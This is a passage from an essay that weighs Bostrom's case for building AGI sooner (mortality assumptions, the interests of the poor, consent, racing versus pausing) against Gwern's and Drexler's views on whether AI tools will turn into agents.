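Ending the diseases of poverty would add decades to some lives but only a few years to the average lifespan worldwide. The 97% figure therefore comes from the hope of ending ageing and can't support an argument based on poverty.

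Building AGI later is usually also an option. Aguirre, for example, would wait until people know how to build it safely. In his later models, Bostrom calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most of them, the best delay is no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. A longer delay achieves little if safety hardly improves, or if it improves so quickly that most of the benefit of waiting comes early.

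Bostrom makes short delays look more harmful than they would be by assuming that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. He uses that rate because it produces the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years. But in a world of 8.2 billion people, it would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies only 62 million.

The assumed death rate can greatly change how long it is best to wait. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% today and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and his formula gives a best wait of about eight months. The actual death rate is about 0.75% a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen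 to about 7%, which takes about ten years.

The ten-year figure is not a recommendation, because nobody knows the risk or how fast it will fall. Bostrom's fuller models also discount the future and allow for a better quality of life after AGI, though they keep the same starting death rate. In the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers and says he planned a second analysis, focused on reducing the risk of extinction, but set it aside. In 2003 he argued that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

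### Should the poor want AGI sooner?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of AGI than people who are comfortable. They have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them may not live until a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor launching sooner. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries' populations are younger, so this is not a reason for them to wait longer.

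Bostrom's argument is the most serious attempt to base a case for speed on the interests of the poor, but it assumes that they would share in the benefits. He mentions that citizens of the country that leads AGI development might gain more than others but leaves the matter outside his paper, even though it is the main question for the poor. A farmer whose district will have no clinic until 2050 would bear the full risk of an earlier launch and might get nothing in return.

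The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out consent. Haggstrom thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, but not of every person, since that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but Bostrom's view of what the poor should prefer is not based on asking them either.

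The surgery comparison has the same weakness. A patient with heart disease can decline the operation, which risks only that patient's life. An AI company that risks everyone's life decides for people who have never heard of it, including many of those it says it wants to help.

### Building AGI without racing to it

Someone can accept that the world should build AGI one day, even fairly soon, without wanting companies and governments to race for it. A race makes each competitor afraid to stop, including when stopping would be most useful.

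Bostrom himself recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rather than a flat-out race. Developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to pause before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers will have the real system to test. The most productive period might last weeks or months, followed by about another year of good progress. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years.

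A close race makes such a pause difficult. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. But he admits that nobody knows who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. Anyone persuaded by his argument therefore has a reason to want less competition near the end of the race, or an agreement between the leaders to pause together.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff from all the major Western ones, have asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. They could still build AGI under such an arrangement, but more slowly.

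Bostrom lists many dangers of pausing. A pause that came too early would use up public patience. A national pause might push development into military projects or less careful countries. If computers kept improving during a pause, progress could be explosive once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, because each generation of healthy leaders would find a reason to wait a little longer. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and place it late, but they don't show that racing is better than moving at a steady pace with agreed safety tests.

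The humanitarian argument is weaker still for any single company. Suppose its rivals are three months behind. Slowing down would then delay AGI by at most three months. Even if AGI could prevent every death of a young child from its first day, the company's haste would save at most 1.25 million lives, which puts the break-even risk at about 0.015%. The company should also count any risk it adds by pushing its rivals to take less care. Military and commercial reasons for racing need a separate defence, since they would apply just as much if AGI did nothing for the poor.

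### Whether tools would stay tools

Aguirre's proposal to build powerful tools instead of AGI would make racing unnecessary for most humanitarian purposes, but only if the tools don't become agents that act on their own. The independent writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are more profitable and more capable.

The economic part of the argument is that as the software gets faster, the person who checks its decisions becomes the slowest step, and so the weak link. In chess, a person and a computer together once played better than either did alone. As the programs improved, the human partners began to lose games through their own mistakes. Companies in many industries will be tempted to remove the person for the same reason.

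Gwern also argues that acting improves thinking, because a system that can choose its own data, run its own experiments and decide how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that only answers questions. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by giving an answer and then stopping. The protein experiment at Ginkgo Bioworks supports the point about learning, because GPT-5 used each round of results to choose the next recipes.

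However, the slowest step also limits what agents can add in medicine. If human decisions take up 5% of a vaccine's development time and recruiting and following volunteers takes up the rest, handing those decisions to agents would shorten development by only about 5%. The temptation to remove people from decisions is greater in clinics, where officers often ignored good advice.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues instead that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He expects AI to provide a growing range of services, each built for a particular task, including developing new services. Together they could do whatever AGI could do, without a single system that pursues its own goals. Developers could test the parts separately and use some to check others.

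Drexler restated the idea in January 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, using large institutions as his model. Several AI systems would propose rival plans, others would look for flaws, people would choose among them, and specialized systems would carry out limited tasks. A malaria programme could work like this, and most of the useful systems in the earlier cases already fit it. Drexler also argues that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, because secret projects and sudden advances make it impossible to know who is ahead.

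Drexler was right in 2019 that people would get most of the value from AI through particular services. But he expected separate components to supply the different skills, and language models turned out to have many of them in one system. That has made broad agents easier to build, and companies are building them. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI and extinction, the labs make AI more independent because doing so makes business sense and users want it.

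Drexler is more convincing about what medicine and farming require, and Gwern about what the market will produce. Even Drexler thought that somebody would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", and that advanced AI services would make that easier. A tools-only path would therefore need rules, such as legal liability for systems that act alone, and enough countries would have to enforce them. Without such rules, a company that kept its AI under human control would lose customers to one that didn't. Bostrom fears that enforcing a ban on AGI could require a powerful apparatus of control, so those who prefer tools have to show that lighter rules would be enough.
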